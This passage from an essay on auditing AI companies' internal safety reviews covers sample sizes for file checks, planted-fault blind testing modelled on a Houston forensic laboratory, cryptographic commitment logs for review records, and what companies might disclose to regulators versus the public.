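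Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut for surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication. After more than 30 cases, the upper limit on the complication rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases. By the same rule, 60 files with no problems give an upper limit of 3/60, or 5%. GAO recommends nearly the same sample size, 58 items, for an auditor who expects to find no violations and wants 95% confidence that no more than 5% of a large set of transactions broke a rule.

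The upper limit is not an estimate of the failure rate. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 60 would come out clean about 55% of the time, so a clean sample doesn't show whether a company's failure rate is 1% or zero. Lowering the limit to 1% would take a clean sample of about 300 files. For a company with 2,500 reviews, a 5% limit allows for up to about 125 bad approvals.

Several assumptions also have to hold:

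- The list of files is complete. Hazel's 53 unreviewed releases have no files, so the sample reveals nothing about them.
- The examiner chooses the files at random, and the company doesn't learn the choice in time to tidy them up.
- The examiner defines a serious failure before opening any file.
- The examiner can recognise one. An examiner who notices only half of the serious failures can support a limit of only about 10%.

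The review also needs a rule for missing files. Under GAO's manual, an item generally counts as a failure if the auditor can't examine it or check it another way. Without such a rule, a company could improve its result by losing its worst files. An examiner who finds a failure also shouldn't keep adding files until the result looks better. One failure in 60 raises the limit to nearly 8%, and the company should publish that figure.

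The examiner read all 45 of Hazel's high-risk releases and sampled only the other approvals, because a simple random sample would have included too few high-risk releases. A sample of 60 from all 475 approvals would include about six of them, and six clean files would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 39% among high-risk releases. GAO describes the same approach for a warehouse, where an auditor might check every item worth more than $10 million and take a sample of the others.

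The 60 sampled files were 14% of Hazel's other 430 approvals, which tightens the limit slightly, to 19 releases, or 4.4%. More than half of the 60 would normally be files that the sorting software had cleared, so the sample also tests that software.

### Planting faults that reviewers don't expect

File sampling depends on the examiner recognising a bad approval. The organisers of a planted-fault test know the right answer in advance, as the investigators did when they sent their fictitious gel to three ethics boards. A company can run such tests all year instead of once.

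The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, has done this since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a quality division, separate from the analysts, submits invented cases that look like ordinary police work. By the end of 2018 it had submitted 973. Analysts had finished 901 of these, all satisfactorily, and had recognised only 51 as tests. The laboratory aimed for the tests to equal about 5% of its normal caseload.

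Making the cases convincing took practice. Analysts noticed that the handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with the wrong hand. One examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun. Analysts who spot a test get a gift card and have to explain what gave it away, while a wrong guess costs them a dollar. The reward encourages analysts to report unconvincing tests so that the laboratory can improve them.

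The tests also revealed faults in the process around the analysts. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for a fingerprint examination, and the laboratory added another check. An ordinary competence test would probably have missed this, because it starts after the sample has reached the analyst.

A reviewer can sometimes pass a test without making a decision. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 of the laboratory's invented firearms cases. Examiners never wrongly matched items from different guns and never wrongly ruled out a match. But they answered "inconclusive" in 31% of comparisons between items from the same gun and 74% of those between items from different guns. Some of the evidence was deliberately difficult, so this was often a reasonable answer. An AI safety reviewer could avoid all wrong approvals by asking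 for "more information" on every hard case. The organisers should therefore decide beforehand which responses count as catching the fault, and publish the undecided cases separately.

Copying the Houston programme would take more work at an AI company. A planted blood sample needs a tube and a form, whereas a planted AI project needs documents, a working demonstration and a team that can answer questions. Some product managers would have to take part, as Houston police officers did when they let the laboratory submit requests under their names. It may be easier to weaken one safeguard in a copy of a real product and submit that. Someone outside the review team would then need the power to block the release, because the faulty product could reach users if reviewers missed the problem.

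A small number of tests also gives only a rough estimate of reviewers' skill. Hazel's reviewers caught 17 of the 19 faults in submissions they took to be real. If the tests were typical, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 99%. Even the low end is well above the rate at Birch, where reviewers caught one bad project in ten. Some tests should also describe a risky product as simple, because otherwise no planted fault would reach Hazel's software.

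### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

After an accident, a company might want to change what a reviewer wrote or add a review that never took place. A cryptographic commitment makes either detectable without requiring the company to publish the record. The company runs the record and a secret random number through a mathematical function that produces a short code. It publishes the code and keeps the record and the number.

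*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains the two properties that make this work. The code reveals nothing about the record (hiding), and it is infeasible to produce a different record that fits the same code (binding). In the paper's example, an insurance company could pass an audit with one AI model and then switch to another. If the company has already published a commitment to the first model, a customer can demand proof that it is still using that model.

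For reviews, the company would compute a code from the file containing each piece of advice on the day a reviewer writes it, and an outside service would stamp the code with the date. An examiner could later recompute the code from the file to check whether anyone had changed it. The method would also suit test plans and lists of what would trigger a delay, such as the conditions under which OpenAI would have launched an older version of GPT-4o.

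If a company makes a separate commitment for each decision, it could commit to both "approve" and "refuse" on the same day and later reveal whichever looked better. Numbered entries in a single log prevent this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends an append-only log, in which a company can add entries but can't delete or change earlier ones without leaving mathematical evidence.

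Outsiders also need copies of the published codes, because a company that controls the only copy could rebuild the whole log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a logging system for AI decisions but classes it as local evidence, because the system has no public service or outside witnesses. A small company could get much of the benefit by sending its examiner a copy of the codes each month.

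Even if a company commits to its review log, the log can contain false records, such as an approval from a reviewer who never read the file. It will also omit any release that nobody submitted for review, so the company needs to commit to its launch list too. Ideally, the company would commit to its complete list of reviews before the examiner draws the sample, so that it couldn't remove an awkward case after learning which files the examiner wanted.

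A record should also identify the exact version of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an audit trail that would show whether a deployed model is the one that testers evaluated. According to the paper, a developer's unverified test results provide "very little confidence" on their own.

### What to publish and what to share in confidence

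Two proposals from 2026 address a similar problem, the risks of models that AI companies use internally. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies give regulators a report as complete as reasonably possible, and give the public a summary with passages removed to protect intellectual property or public safety. Companies would give regulators the details of how they guard against their own employees in a separate confidential annex, since a dishonest employee could use them.

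In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that developers publish general information about a model's abilities, uses, safeguards and oversight, and send sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. One of their four priority disclosures is the share of changes to a company's training process that a human expert reviews, which is a form of coverage. They also considered asking for the total number of internal deployments, but gave it lower priority than what the models do, how independently they work and how the company monitors them.

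Applied to reviews, this division would make all of Hazel's page public. The files, the reviewers' names and opinions, and the details of unreleased products would go only to the examiner and, where the law allows, a regulator. Brundage and colleagues would also give the company's board the full audit report. They suggest that only some of the auditors see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

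Delaney and colleagues add that a company should explain what it leaves out, because readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the work. They cite METR's assessment of GPT-5, in which METR stated that the model's limited abilities made some sabotage tests unnecessary. They also want each report to include the strongest arguments against its conclusion.

Both proposals favour reports at least every three months, and sooner after a significant change. An annual page like Hazel's is probably enough for ordinary products, but a company could develop and use a dangerous model between two annual reports.

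Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may not be able to verify such reports, but think companies have little incentive to mislead, partly because a written record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic, since drug companies often left the FDA's reasons for refusing approval out of their press releases, even though the agency had the letters stating them. This is another reason to fix the list of fields in advance.

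### Objections to fuller disclosure

Trade secrets are a much weaker reason for withholding totals than for withholding files, but small numbers can still reveal confidential information. If a company refused one high-risk product in a year and employees already knew which team's launch had been stopped, publishing the figure could confirm rumours about the refusal. The company could reduce this risk by combining risk levels or delaying publication. Charnock and colleagues suggest a short delay for information about how a company's models are related, with auditors and regulators getting it first.

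Security needs more care, because attackers could use a list of unreviewed products to decide where to look for faults. Hazel's page gives the number of these releases without naming them. Once the company has fixed a fault, the case for secrecy is usually weaker.

Lawyers may worry, with reason, that a published override will become evidence against the company. If a product injures someone, a record that the chief executive ignored the reviewers would help the victim's case. But the record exists whether or not the company publishes the total, and a court may be able to demand it. The company can reduce the risk of an accidental misstatement by defining its terms, giving a cut-off date and correcting errors promptly. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for good-faith auditing and safety research, provided that auditors follow established good practice. Extending such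 protection to the company's decision to release a dangerous product would be a mistake.

A more serious worry is that reviewers will stop writing down what they think. A reviewer who expects outsiders to read the file may write "some concerns remain" instead of "this will hurt people". Managers may also avoid looking for problems that they would have to report. Charnock and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that outside reviewers could agree to keep some findings confidential. It would also help to publish totals while protecting individual opinions, and to give companies time to fix problems before publication. Audit firms, for example, get a year before the PCAOB publishes criticism of their quality controls. Neither measure removes the problem completely, so an examiner should be suspicious if files become shorter and blander after a company starts publishing.

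Finally, people may try to improve the figures without improving the reviews. Managers can raise coverage by exempting more products, or reduce escapes by calling serious faults minor. A target for the stop rate would be especially harmful, because reviewers could meet it by refusing harmless projects, as Cedar's nervous reviewers did. Companies shouldn't tie anyone's pay to these numbers, and readers should look at related fields together, because a rise in coverage means little if the entry rule became narrower in the same year. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and protect the criteria against gaming, which makes it harder to get better results without better reviews.

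Disclosure also takes staff time. Hundl and colleagues think a programme of hidden tests needs at least two full-time people, which is a lot compared with Hazel's four reviewers but little for a company the size of Microsoft. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal models to come at the start, when a company has to inventory them. Much the same is probably true of listing releases. A company without such a list can't know which releases its reviewers missed.

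### If a company will publish only three fields

The three most useful fields are coverage by risk level, overrides, and an outside examiner's findings. Coverage shows how many products were never reviewed, and a company can't report it properly without defining what counts as a release and a review. Overrides show whether managers followed the reviewers' advice. The examiner's findings, from sampled files or planted faults, indicate whether that advice was sound.

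This leaves out the stop rate, which many readers would ask for first, because Alder, Birch and Cedar had the same stop rate despite very different reviewers. Hours and staff numbers are also less urgent to disclose, because hurried reviews should produce bad approvals that an examiner can find. Escapes matter a lot, but customers and researchers can discover some of them without the company's help.

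If a company won't admit an examiner, the third figure it discloses should be its count of escapes. Outsiders can compare that count with the faults they already know about, and if it is too low, they have a reason to doubt the other two figures.
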